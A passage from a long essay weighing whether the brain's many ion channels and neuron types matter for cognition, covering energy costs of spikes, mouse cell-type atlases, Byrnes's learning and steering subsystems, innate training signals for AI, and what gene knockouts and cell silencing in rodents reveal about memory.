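Energy better explains how channels open and close. A spike has to charge the membrane, and the membrane's capacitance and the change in voltage determine the minimum sodium needed. For a square micrometre of membrane and a change of 100 millivolts, the minimum is about 6,200 ions. If potassium starts to leave while sodium is still coming in, the two currents partly cancel, and the cell needs more sodium to reach the same voltage. The squid's cell lets in four times the minimum, about 25,000 ions, and uses 8,300 ATP to remove them.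 Cortical pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, let in 1.24 times the minimum, so the same patch uses about 2,600 ATP.

The energy saving comes from sodium channels that shut quickly and potassium channels that open late, so this explanation applies to particular kinds of channel. But it doesn't favour the same arrangement in every cell. Howarth and colleagues used an overlap factor of 1.04 for granule cells and 2 for Purkinje cells, which fire much faster. A cell that fires fast needs potassium channels that end each spike promptly, which causes some overlap between the sodium and potassium currents. Selection for both energy efficiency and speed could preserve several channel types where selection for energy efficiency alone might preserve one.

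Human neurons may have saved energy in another way. In 2021, Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and others at MIT compared layer 5 pyramidal cells, a type of cortical neuron, in 10 mammals from the Etruscan shrew to humans. They measured two kinds of voltage-gated potassium channel and the HCN channel, which carries both potassium and sodium. Species with larger neurons had more channels on each patch of membrane, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but fewer large neurons fit in a given volume. These effects cancelled out in nine of the species, which had about the same number of channels per volume of cortex.

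Humans are an exception to the trend. *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review of epilepsy research, puts human conductance (how easily ions cross the membrane) per volume of cortex at about a quarter of the predicted value. The MIT team hypothesizes that having fewer ion channels frees energy for more elaborate synapses or more frequent spikes. Nobody has yet shown where the saved energy goes, or whether chimpanzees have the same reduction. The human tissue also came from people having surgery for epilepsy, and epilepsy can alter neurons.

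If the finding holds up, it affects Lennie's budget, which assumed that a patch of human membrane uses as much energy at rest as a patch of rat membrane. Fewer channels would mean less leakage, leaving more energy for spikes than Lennie calculated.

The finding concerns the number of channels, not the number of types. Humans, who have the most capable brain, appear to have fewer channels than expected in these cells, but nothing in the measurements suggests that they lost any channel gene. The result is therefore not evidence that thinking needs more channels or fewer types.

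### Whether evolution minimises energy at all

Several findings don't fit a brain that simply minimizes energy use. For example, some brainstem neurons compare the arrival times of sounds at the two ears, and they need very large currents to detect tiny differences in timing. According to *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, one of these cells uses about 6.2 billion ATP per second to process input, over four times the estimate for a cortical pyramidal neuron.

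Well-fed animals also use more energy than they have to. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* describes recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching a film of natural scenes. In mice on restricted food, the excitatory currents at synapses were 29% smaller, and so was the estimated energy needed to reverse them, although the neurons fired as often as before. Using less energy made the neurons' responses less precise. Since the brain can cut this energy use by almost a third when food is short, it evidently uses the extra energy for precision the rest of the time.

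Physics also limits how thin axons can be. Thinner axons would use less energy and take up less space, but Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that ion channels sometimes open at random. In an axon much thinner than the thinnest real ones, a single opening could often set off a false spike. Axon thickness is therefore a compromise between efficiency and reliability.

The drift calculation also limits what energy can explain. With an effective population of 10,000, selection can't reliably favour a saving smaller than about one part in 4,000 of the brain's energy. A change in spike shape across the whole cortex could easily save that much, but a special channel in one small group of neurons probably couldn't. Energy is therefore a plausible reason for features found in billions of neurons, but a weak one for most of the rare cell types in the atlases. *Power Consumption During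 Neuronal Computation* (2014) leaves open whether the design of nerve cells minimises energy use. The evidence fits the looser claim that selection trades energy against speed, precision and reliability, and only where the amounts of energy are large enough.

### What ample power lets a machine omit

The economy argument is sound where a feature exists to save energy. Late-opening potassium channels, for example, reduce the work of pumping sodium. A chip has no sodium to pump, so its designers can ignore these channels as a way to save energy, even if power is scarce.

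Machines need energy too, and some people doubt that it will be plentiful. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) compares a brain running on about 12 watts with a supercomputer that draws 21 million watts, and concludes that superintelligence on present-day chips would need more energy than civilisation can supply. The comparison is weak because there is no agreed way to convert a brain's work into computer operations. Even if energy did limit AI, engineers would have to find ways to save it that suit chips, and those might be very different from the brain's.

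*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* notes that adding two numbers on a chip may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. It proposes artificial units with active dendrites, which reduce this data movement by processing signals locally before passing them on. Copying that feature might reduce the energy a network uses, but a network without it could still do the same work using more electricity.

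## The case that most neuron types serve innate drives, not general learning

Energy use can't explain why evolution kept rare cell types, because they use so little. Their location in the brain is a better clue. In mice, most neuron types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which control functions such as hunger, sleep and breathing. Far fewer lie in the regions that do most of an animal's learning.

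### Where the types are

Yao and colleagues placed almost all of their 5,205 neuronal clusters in six broad groups, by region and transmitter.

| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby regions | 1,051 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
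| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The second and third groups overlap. The six rows add up to 5,591, so at least 386 clusters appear twice. Counting those once, the cortex, hippocampus, olfactory areas and striatum together have at most 1,182 clusters, less than a quarter of the total. The last two rows don't overlap and together contain 2,471 clusters, almost half the total.

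Sampling doesn't explain the difference. The cortex, counted together with the hippocampus and olfactory areas, has 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major division of the mouse brain, and the team profiled far more cells from it, but they found only a moderate number of clusters there. Those clusters tend to spread over wide areas, while clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are usually confined to one small area.

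A second team, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, got a similar result with a different method in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023). They sequenced 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and found 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. They then mapped many of the clusters to their locations in slices of another mouse brain, and counted how many types were needed to account for 95% of the mapped signal in each small structure. The average count was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the two main parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla.

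Siletti and colleagues also reported high diversity among human midbrain and hindbrain neurons. About 99% of human neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, so if the mouse pattern holds in people, most human neuron types are found among the remaining 1%.

### Copying a standard unit or adding special ones

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has an explanation for this pattern. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the brain by volume exists only to run algorithms that learn from scratch. A region that learns from scratch starts out like an untrained neural network, with useless output that experience gradually improves. This is narrower than plasticity, because a genetically wired reflex can still have one adjustable setting.

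Byrnes calls these regions the learning subsystem. They include the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It runs innate reflexes and sends the learning regions signals, such as reward, that determine what they learn.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who led the second mouse atlas, apply this idea to cell types in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. A learning region can process whatever input it receives, so similar tissue can handle vision, language or mathematics. Evolution could therefore enlarge the region by adding copies of a standard unit, such as the minicolumn, a narrow vertical strip of cortical cells. They compare this to giving an artificial neural network more weights without changing its code.

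They compare the steering regions to "business logic", a software term for code that spells out specific rules, such as tax-filing rules. Their main example is swallowing, which has to fit in with breathing and respond to what is in the mouth and stomach. An animal can't safely learn this by trial and error, because one mistake could choke it. Chen and Macosko count swallowing among hundreds of fixed behaviours, each with its own inputs, outputs and timing, and argue that each needs specialised cells.

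Another of Byrnes's examples helps explain why innate circuits might need distinct cells. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but experience determines which of its neurons do so. The genes therefore can't connect those neurons to an escape circuit in advance, and the mouse needs a separate, innate detector in the brainstem. As that detector develops, its axons find the right target cells partly by recognising molecules on their surfaces. Cells with different connections therefore often have different gene activity, which an atlas will record as different types.

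### Plotting types against neurons

Chen and Macosko describe the contrast as two scaling laws. If a region has N neurons and T types, a power law says that

T = c × N^a

where c is a constant and a is the slope of the line on a plot with logarithmic axes. They compare neuron counts for regions of the mouse brain with the number of types in each. They describe a as less than 1 in the learning regions, where types increase more slowly than neurons, and greater than 1 in the steering regions. With an exponent of 0.2, for example, doubling the neurons adds about 15% more types, while with 1.2 it multiplies the types by about 2.3.

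The fits are less informative than the word "law" suggests, because the slope depends on how many types neighbouring areas share. Suppose two hindbrain nuclei each have 10,000 neurons and 20 types, and share no types. Combining them doubles both neurons and types, which gives a slope of 1. If two cortical areas of the same size share the same 20 types, combining them doubles the neurons but adds no types, which gives a slope of 0. Much of the difference in slope may therefore restate the atlases' finding that cortical areas share their types and deep nuclei mostly don't.

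A slope above 1 would also mean that types in larger steering regions have fewer neurons each. That can't continue indefinitely, because a region can't have more types than neurons. The fits compare regions within one adult brain. To show how the number of types changes when evolution enlarges a region, researchers would need to compare species.

The number of genes probably isn't what limits the cortex to so few neuron types. Mammals have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but a type doesn't need a gene of its own. For 93% of their clusters, Langlieb and colleagues found a small combination of genes, typically three, that picked out the cluster. Yao and colleagues used 534 marker genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, and there are about 25 million ways to choose three of them. Development can't produce every combination, but the number available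 is still very large.

Selection sets a stronger limit, because it preserves a neuron type only if the type is useful enough to outweigh chance. If Byrnes is right, an extra type in a general-purpose learning region would often bring little benefit, but an extra type in the brainstem might handle a danger that would kill the animal before it could learn about it.

### Whether each cluster has its own job

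The locations of the clusters are well established, but it is less clear that each has a separate function. The two mouse atlases have similar totals but differ on some of the best-known groups of neurons.

| Neurons that release | Clusters, Yao and colleagues | Clusters, Langlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | 67 | 13 |
| Acetylcholine | 48 | 102 |
| Serotonin | 20 | 25 |

The teams sampled cells differently and used different rules to assign transmitters, which may account for much of the gap. But if clusters were natural units with one function each, two surveys of the same species should agree more closely than these did.

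The counts for the deep regions could also be too high or too low. Yao and colleagues used a lower threshold for splitting some hindbrain neurons, which raised the number of types there. They also lost many large midbrain and hindbrain neurons when they took the tissue apart, so they may have missed some types. Langlieb and colleagues split a cluster only if at least three genes distinguished the parts, and they also found most of the diversity in these regions, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the lower threshold.

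The number of clusters matters, and so does how much they differ. In the atlas by Yao and colleagues, clusters within the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain tend to differ in fewer genes than clusters within the cortex, thalamus or cerebellum. Some of the differences may reflect where a cell developed. Neurons of the medulla, for example, express Hox genes, which set position along the embryo from head to tail. Two groups of neurons at different positions could therefore do the same job and still appear as two types.

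Some clusters may even be temporary states. Langlieb and colleagues say researchers need samples from different times of day, and from animals facing different challenges, to learn which clusters are fixed during development and which can change in adulthood.

The best evidence that neuron types have separate jobs comes from experiments on particular cells. Researchers have made rodents thirsty or nauseous by stimulating specific groups of neurons. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company. Chen and Macosko also cite a study of air hunger, but it concerned sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, whose cell bodies lie outside the brain.

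These experiments cover a small part of the list. Langlieb and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of their types are largely unstudied. Some neurons in the deep regions serve neither drives nor general learning, such as the brainstem cells that compare when a sound reaches each ear. Most neuron types plausibly serve survival functions of some kind, but "innate drives" is too narrow a label for all of them.

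### Where the two subsystems blur

Learning regions have a fair number of neuron types, though the same types repeat across them. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in individual cortical areas than in many deep nuclei. The deep regions have more types overall because they contain many small nuclei with different cells.

Some of that mixture probably matters for learning. In the cortex and hippocampus, different inhibitory neurons control bursts of firing, adjust the timing of spikes, or inhibit other inhibitory neurons, which frees the cells those neurons were suppressing. Langlieb and colleagues found close relatives of the cortical inhibitory types throughout the forebrain, so many circuits may use cells like these. Even if Byrnes's division is right, a learning region might need all of its types or only a few.

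Cortical areas also differ, mostly in the proportions of their cell types but also in some molecular details. Chen and Macosko interpret these differences as adjustments to hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training a network. The analogy is plausible, but no one has yet worked out which setting a particular difference in cell types corresponds to.

The border between the subsystems is uncertain in several places:

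- **Amygdala.** Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem, but Yao and colleagues found that neurons in part of it resemble those of the hypothalamus closely enough to group the two together.
- **Cerebellum.** The cerebellum's outer layer fits the picture of a repeated learning circuit. Neurons in its deep nuclei, which carry its output, are more like those of the medulla.
- **Thalamus.** Chen and Macosko include the thalamus among the deep regions rich in types, but Yao and colleagues found relatively few there.

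Byrnes grants that it can be somewhat arbitrary to assign the circuitry of a connection between the two subsystems to one side. The subsystems also work together to produce behaviour. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the cortex affects behaviour through older motor centres below it, so the deep regions help carry out learned actions as well as reward them.

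Dopamine is the clearest case of a steering signal that cognition needs. Most of the neurons that send it to the striatum are in the midbrain, and it helps determine which synapses in the striatum strengthen after an action. A brain organized this way therefore needs some of the steering subsystem's cell types for cognition, even though they store little of what the animal learns. Chen and Macosko find the same interdependence in mental illness. Much of the genetic risk for schizophrenia acts in neurons of the cortex and striatum, while antipsychotic drugs act largely on dopamine signalling.

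The division is also less clear for molecules. Langlieb and colleagues found that neurons in the hypothalamus were no more likely to use neuropeptides than neurons elsewhere. Across the brain, 92% of clusters had receptors for more than three neuropeptides. The hypothalamus and midbrain make more of the highly specialised peptides, such as oxytocin. But even if innate drives explain the variety of neuron types, they leave most of the variety in peptides, and nearly all of the variety in ion channels, unexplained.

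Researchers also disagree about how old the types are. Yao and colleagues suggest the deep regions are older and have changed little, while cell types in the cortex and its neighbours have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think steering regions are still gaining types, while learning regions have kept similar numbers. If Yao and colleagues are right, the types evolution has retained longest mostly serve survival. If Chen and Macosko are right, some deep types are recent, and the argument from long retention doesn't apply to them.

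### Goals and training signals for machines

If most neuron types serve innate functions, most are probably irrelevant to a machine's ability to reason, but studying some of them may still help researchers decide what a machine should learn. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals. He argues in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third.

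Marblestone made the same case in December 2025 in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Engineers like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. Evolution may instead have built many objectives, for different brain areas and stages of development, which together act as a curriculum. Marblestone calls this a "personal hunch" and says nobody knows what objective the cortex is trained on.

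There is some evidence for varied training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's reward depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, which makes it more elaborate than a fixed reward for food.

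Byrnes proposes how innate rewards could respond to learned ideas. Someone might feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired scientist, but no gene can specify "admired scientist". According to Byrnes, some circuits in the learning subsystem are trained to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, such as flinch or laugh. A circuit that predicts flinching might at first respond only to a spider on the skin, and later to the word "spider", because the word also helps it predict a flinch. Marblestone says in the essay that the theory has not been worked out in full biological detail, and testing it could take years of large-scale brain mapping.

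Support for these ideas is less independent than it may look. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the subsystem concept and Marblestone for conversations, while Marblestone cites their atlas as evidence for Byrnes's ideas. The atlas by Yao and colleagues is independent evidence for the distribution of cell types, but it doesn't test whether the deep regions provide a rich set of training signals.

Chen and Macosko's own example from AI, the chess program AlphaZero, learned to play better than any human from a simple reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But it could lose countless games while learning, whereas an animal may not survive its first serious mistake. Varied innate rewards may therefore matter most when experience is scarce or dangerous, and much less for a machine that can practise in simulation or learn from huge amounts of text.

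Chen and Macosko also see a lesson for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Engineers usually train a language model first and then adjust it using a reward model based on human ratings. Evolution gave animals many opposing drives, and Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because it has nothing comparable. But their own examples show that a large set of drives can fail too. Caribou migrate according to day length, but a warming climate has changed when the plants they eat grow, so they no longer arrive at the right time. People's taste for calorie-rich food helped their ancestors but now contributes to obesity.

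Even if machines need richer goals, engineers could write them in software without building any neuron types. Machines probably wouldn't need every human drive either. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI would need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to people and language. Without that, it might spend its time finding patterns in clouds. He doubts that general intelligence requires hunger, disgust or social instincts, and points out that people with autism or psychopathy can be highly intelligent despite having different social drives. They still have most human drives, so these cases show only that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular set of social instincts.

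Byrnes thinks the necessary part might be easy to build. To make a system attend to language, for instance, engineers might need only a program that detects human speech. A language model doesn't need such a program, because its training data consists largely of human writing.

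## What happens when genes or cells are removed

If the mind needs nearly every channel, peptide and neuron type in the brain, removing one should usually damage learning, memory or reasoning. If many of these parts overlap in function or serve innate drives, most removals should leave those abilities intact. Researchers have removed hundreds of genes and many groups of cells from laboratory rodents. Some removals damaged memory, some improved it, and some had no measurable effect.

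### How researchers remove a part

A knockout is an animal in which researchers have disabled a chosen gene. In the simplest kind, every cell lacks the gene from conception. The loss affects the heart, muscles and gut as well as the brain, which develops without the gene.

A conditional knockout removes a gene only from chosen cells. Researchers first breed mice with a short DNA tag on each side of the gene. The tags do no harm by themselves. They then cross these mice with others that make an enzyme called Cre only in certain cells. Cre cuts out whatever lies between the tags, so the offspring lose the gene in those cells and keep it elsewhere. Some forms of Cre work only after the animal receives a drug, which lets researchers wait until it is an adult to remove the gene.

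Silencing stops cells from communicating but leaves their own genes intact. A common method uses a virus to deliver the gene for tetanus toxin, in a form that only cells with the enzyme Cre can use. The toxin destroys a protein that neurons need to release transmitter. Other methods use proteins that respond to light or a drug, so researchers can silence cells briefly and let them recover. Silencing shows whether a circuit needs signals from those cells, but not whether the cells had to differ from their neighbours in gene activity.

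### Losses that damage learning or memory

Kv4.2 is a potassium channel that dampens incoming signals in the dendrites of neurons in the cortex and hippocampus. Smith, Gao and Lugo (2017), in *Kv4.2 knockout mice display learning and memory deficits in the Lashley maze*, tested nine mice without the channel and 11 normal mice. Over three days, each mouse ran 15 times through a four-lane maze with dead ends and a sweet jelly at the finish. The mice without the channel entered dead ends or doubled back more often. The gap between the groups was about one and a half standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly a typical mouse's distance from the average score). The paper gives the probability of such a gap arising by chance as below 0.001, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.003, which is still good evidence.

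The mice without Kv4.2 improved with practice, and by the end they did about as well as normal mice. In earlier experiments, such mice were worse at finding a hidden platform in water and at remembering where they had received a shock. Those tests are stressful, so stress could have caused their poor results, but the jelly maze makes that less likely. Mice apparently need Kv4.2 to learn such tasks at the usual speed, but they can learn at least one of them without it.

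The clearest result for a group of cells comes from CA2, a small region of the hippocampus. In 2014 Frederick Hitti and Steven Siegelbaum of Columbia University silenced the main excitatory neurons there with tetanus toxin. A normal mouse spends more time investigating a stranger than a mouse it has met, but the mice with silenced CA2 neurons did not. According to *A hippocampal circuit linking dorsal CA2 to ventral CA1*, they were as sociable as before, and their memory for places, contexts and objects was intact.

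*Regulation of Social Recognition Memory in the Hippocampal Circuits* reports that destroying the CA2 neurons also impaired social memory. Brief, reversible silencing had the same effect, whether the mouse was forming, storing or recalling the memory at the time. The brain can adapt to a permanent loss, which can hide an effect, while sudden silencing can disturb other regions, which can exaggerate one. Since both methods impaired social memory, the finding is probably not an artefact of either.

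CA2 neurons also have receptors for the neuropeptides vasopressin and oxytocin. *Simultaneous Knockouts of the Oxytocin and Vasopressin 1b Receptors in Hippocampal CA2* describes earlier work in which mice without the vasopressin receptor in these cells could not recognise a familiar mouse. So the mouse brain needs both CA2 and one of its peptide receptors to remember other mice, but the tests did not show that it needs them for other kinds of cognition.

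### Losses with mixed effects or none

BK channels let potassium out of a neuron when its voltage and calcium rise, which helps to end each spike. In *Mice with Deficient BK Channel Function Show Impaired Prepulse Inhibition*, Typlt, Mirkowski and colleagues (2013) trained about 14 mice without these channels to find a platform hidden just under the surface of a pool. These mice took 38.8 seconds on average to find it, compared with 22.1 seconds for normal mice, although both groups swam equally fast. By the last trial on the fourth day, the mice without the channels had caught up. When the researchers removed the platform, these mice spent 56% of their time in the correct quarter of the pool and normal mice spent 52%, where chance would give 25%. Typlt and colleagues conclude that the channels matter for learning but not for storing or recalling memories.

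The evidence that working memory was normal is weaker. It comes from a Y-shaped maze, where a mouse that remembers its last few moves tends to visit all three arms in turn. Both groups did so in about 52% of their entries. But the team counted the first two entries in the total, even though they cannot complete a set of three. The knockouts made 22 entries and normal mice 11, so this lowered the normal mice's score more. Leaving out the first two entries gives roughly 57% for the knockouts and 63% for normal mice. With 15 mice in each group, the experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a difference of that size.

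The same knockouts had a tremor and less than half the normal grip strength. A wild animal would need BK channels for its muscles even if they did not help its memory.

Mice with no working copy of KCNQ2, the potassium channel gene discussed earlier, die around birth. Tracy, Wilton and colleagues therefore compared mice with one working copy to normal mice, using 144 animals in total (*Heterozygous Deletion of Epilepsy Gene KCNQ2 Has Negligible Effects on Learning*, 2022). The mice with one copy learned to avoid a chamber where they received shocks in about as many attempts as normal mice, and they remembered it equally well one and two days later. They hesitated longer during training, but the researchers could not establish why. In object memory tests, females of both groups showed no preference for anything new, so the team compared only males, 14 normal and eight with one working copy,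 and found no difference.

The result is consistent with the fact that most children with one disabled copy develop normally. Mice with a defective KCNQ2 subunit do learn poorly, but they also have seizures. Researchers can't yet say how much of the learning problem comes directly from the defective channel and how much from the seizures.

Serotonin is harder to classify. The brain and gut make it with different enzymes, so researchers can remove it from the brain alone. When Natalia Alenina and colleagues did this in 2009, about half the mice died within four weeks of birth. The survivors grew slowly and the mothers neglected their pups, but the mice could reach adulthood and breed. In a 2008 study, Dai and colleagues removed nearly all the brain's serotonin neurons by disabling a gene that those neurons need to develop. Their mice were worse than normal mice at learning the position of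 a platform in water, but better at remembering a place where they had received a shock. Mice need brain serotonin to thrive, but lacking it does not impair every kind of memory.

Prairie voles form lasting pairs. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* reports that voles born without a working oxytocin receptor still preferred their partners after a week together, although oxytocin had seemed essential to the bond for decades. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which oxytocin infused into a female's brain made her prefer a particular male, and a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors prevented the preference.

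The voles' brains may have adapted as they developed. The drugs may also have acted on vasopressin receptors, which are similar. A week may also be long enough to hide a delay, and some evidence for this comes from friendships. In 2025 Annaliese Beery's laboratory at Berkeley reported that voles without the receptor took up to a week to prefer a familiar companion of the same sex, while normal voles took about a day. As with Kv4.2 and BK channels, the loss seems to have delayed the result without preventing it.

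### Losses that improve memory

HCN1 is a channel that opens when a neuron's voltage drops and raises the voltage again. In *HCN Channels*, Herrmann, Schnorr and Ludwig (2015) review experiments that removed it from mice. Mice that lacked HCN1 throughout the body looked healthy but were poor at learning fast movements, because Purkinje cells in the cerebellum fired much less than normal after a silent period. Mice that lost it only in the forebrain, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, were better than normal at learning and remembering places. In the hippocampus, HCN1 weakens signals that arrive at the far ends of dendrites, and without it the synapses there strengthen more easily.

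HCN1's role in the cerebellum explains why the species keeps the gene, but not why the hippocampus uses it. Selection could have switched HCN1 off in the hippocampus alone, much as the researchers did, so the channel is probably useful there too. One likely benefit is protection against seizures, since mice without HCN1 have them more easily.

The HCN1 channel can also do harm after stress. In *Effects of post-stress corticosterone on hippocampal excitability and behavior*, Kim, Kim and Michael (2026) restrained male mice for two hours, made them swim for 15 minutes, anaesthetised them, and then injected them with corticosterone, a stress hormone. Ten days later the mice had poorer working memory and poorer memory of where they had received a shock. Deleting HCN1 in one part of the hippocampus prevented these problems, and raising HCN1 levels caused the same problems in stressed mice that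 had not received the hormone.

HCN1 is one of several exceptions. Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, lists 47 lines of mice with better memory than normal, 26 of which had lost a gene. Lee adds that most mutations of brain genes impair cognition.

Several of the improvements also came with harm, or depended on the test or the animal's age. Mice without Gcn2, which helps to control protein production, did better in the water maze but worse at remembering where they had received a shock. Mice without one potassium channel component improved only in old age. Deleting Dicer1, a gene needed to make small regulatory RNAs, strengthened memory for a while before the neurons began to degenerate. Mice without BEC1, a potassium channel found mainly in the forebrain, had better working memory, spatial memory and attention, but another group reported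 in 2010 that mice without the same channel had an overactive hippocampus and seizures.

Lee points out that synapses strengthened more easily in many of these animals, and argues that this is how their memory improved. But synapses also strengthen more easily in mice without Kv4.2, and those mice learn more slowly, so easier strengthening does not always improve learning. Still, the list shows that selection has not set every gene to the level that gives the best memory.

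### Why a mild result proves little

A knockout can look normal because other genes or cells make up for the loss, which biologists call compensation. In 2008, Jeanne Nerbonne and colleagues found a clear example in mice without the potassium channel Kv4.2. Neurons in the cortex had lost most of the current that the channel carries, but other potassium currents had grown and the cells fired almost normally.

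Kcnc3, another potassium channel gene, may be a second example. Mice without it had seemed nearly normal apart from a slightly odd walk. In *A missense mutation in Kcnc3 causes hippocampal learning deficits in mice* (2022), Xu, Shimomura and colleagues gave male mice a chemical that causes random mutations, tested more than 20,000 descendants for memory of a shock, and traced one family's poor memory to a single changed amino acid in the Kcnc3 protein. Mice with two copies of the mutation froze 46% less than normal littermates when they returned to the place where they had received the shock. Making the same change in healthy mice by gene editing reproduced the problem.

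As with KCNQ2, a faulty subunit can do more damage than a missing one. Kcnc3 subunits form channels together with subunits from related genes, which can replace missing Kcnc3 subunits but can't stop a faulty one from disrupting the channel. The mutation is therefore good evidence that the brain needs this group of channels to learn normally, but weaker evidence that it needs Kcnc3 in particular. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the earlier knockouts may have had a learning problem that nobody looked for.

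Researchers can reduce compensation between related genes by removing the whole family. *How TRPC Channels Modulate Hippocampal Function* (Gualdani and Gailly, 2020) describes mice lacking all seven TRPC genes, which code for channels that let calcium and sodium into cells. In one part of the cortex, these mice's neurons could still keep firing after a stimulus ended, an ability some researchers had attributed to TRPC channels. This is more convincing evidence that such firing doesn't require the channels than a normal result from mice lacking only one of the genes.

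Sample size is another reason to distrust a mild result. Suppose an experiment compares two groups of n mice, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and should detect a real difference four times out of five. The smallest difference it can reliably detect, measured in standard deviations, is about

2.8 × √(2/n)

The exact values, which are slightly higher for small groups, are:

| Mice in each group | Smallest difference detected four times out of five |
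|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 15 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| about 1,570 | 0.1 |

Human IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a study with 15 subjects per group would reliably detect only a loss of at least about 16 points. It would miss a loss of seven or eight points about three times out of four. The comparison of object memory in KCNQ2 mice, which had 14 animals in one group and eight in the other, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

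Experiments with small groups also exaggerate the effects they find. With groups of nine and 11 mice, as in the Kv4.2 experiment, a difference must exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is smaller, any experiment of this size that detects it will overstate it. Small groups make comparisons between genes less reliable too. Horner, Norris and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and reaction times in mouse touchscreen tests*, concluded that mutations in five synaptic genes affect learning and reaction times differently, but their groups had between five and 16 mice. In groups that small, two mutations with the same effect can easily look different because one result reaches significance and the other just misses it.

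Laboratory life is also easy, with food, warmth and no predators, so it can hide the harm done by a genetic change. The two Hox genes described earlier are an example. Mice seem healthy in the laboratory when their Hoxb1 gene is altered to make the Hoxa1 protein. In 2015 James Ruff, Wayne Potts and colleagues at the University of Utah released such mice into large pens with normal ones, where they had to compete for territory and mates. The altered gene's share fell from 50% to about 42% among the offspring, a large disadvantage that ordinary cage tests had not revealed.

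The effect of testing more conditions is clearest in yeast, because researchers can grow thousands of mutants at once. In a rich medium, about 80% of yeast genes can be deleted without obvious effect. But in 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of more than 1,100 tests with different drugs and stresses. By comparison, Komiyama's survey of synaptic genes, one of the largest in mice, used 16 behaviours.

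In 2004 Gill Bejerano and colleagues identified 481 "ultraconserved" stretches of DNA, each at least 200 letters long and identical in humans, mice and rats. Many do not code for protein, and some act as switches for genes that guide development. In 2007 Nadav Ahituv and colleagues deleted four of these stretches from mice, one at a time. The mice lived, bred and showed no serious abnormality. This was surprising because the DNA had barely changed in tens of millions of years.

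In 2018 Diane Dickel and colleagues studied four ultraconserved switches near Arx, a gene that the developing brain needs, by deleting them singly and in pairs. These mice also lived and bred, but nearly all the lines had abnormal growth or brains, with changes in the numbers of some neurons. Evidently an animal can survive in a cage without DNA that selection would protect.

These results don't show that every apparently harmless knockout impairs intelligence. The yeast screens measured growth and the pen experiments measured breeding, so the hidden defects they found show that the organism needs the missing part, but not that thinking depends on it. A negative result also limits how large the effect can be. If 60 mice without a gene learn as well as 60 normal mice on a range of tasks, the gene can't be making a large difference to those tasks in that brain, though related genes might be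 compensating for its loss.

### Why a severe result also proves little

Removing a gene or cell can cause damage that has little to do with its normal function. *Loss of HCN2 in Dorsal Hippocampus of Young Adult Mice* describes an attempt to reduce HCN2, a relative of HCN1, in the hippocampus of adult mice. The animals' spatial memory became worse, but many neurons in the region had also died. Because damage to the hippocampus impairs spatial memory whatever its cause, the result does not by itself show that HCN2 helps to store locations.

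Sudden silencing can also mislead. In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues trained rats to press a lever in a precise rhythm. Briefly switching off the motor cortex disrupted the movement, but rats whose motor cortex the researchers had destroyed recovered the skill without retraining. Other regions could evidently produce the movement, but not immediately after losing their usual input. This is why it matters that lasting and brief silencing of CA2 gave similar results.

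Even when removing a part causes specific damage, this shows only that the evolved system depends on the part. Removing genes from modern yeast would show that all three proteins in the ring of its proton pump are essential, although an ancestor needed only two. Brains may contain many such dependencies, and removing a part cannot distinguish them from cases where the part improved the brain.

The ion channel HCN1 in the cerebellum shows how a function can be separated from the part that performs it. When inhibition lowers a Purkinje cell's voltage, HCN1 brings it back up, so the cell responds to the next input in much the same way whatever happened before. Without the channel, recent activity alters the cell's response, and the mouse learns movements badly. HCN1's function here is to return the cell to a standard starting state, which a computer does by resetting a number in memory.

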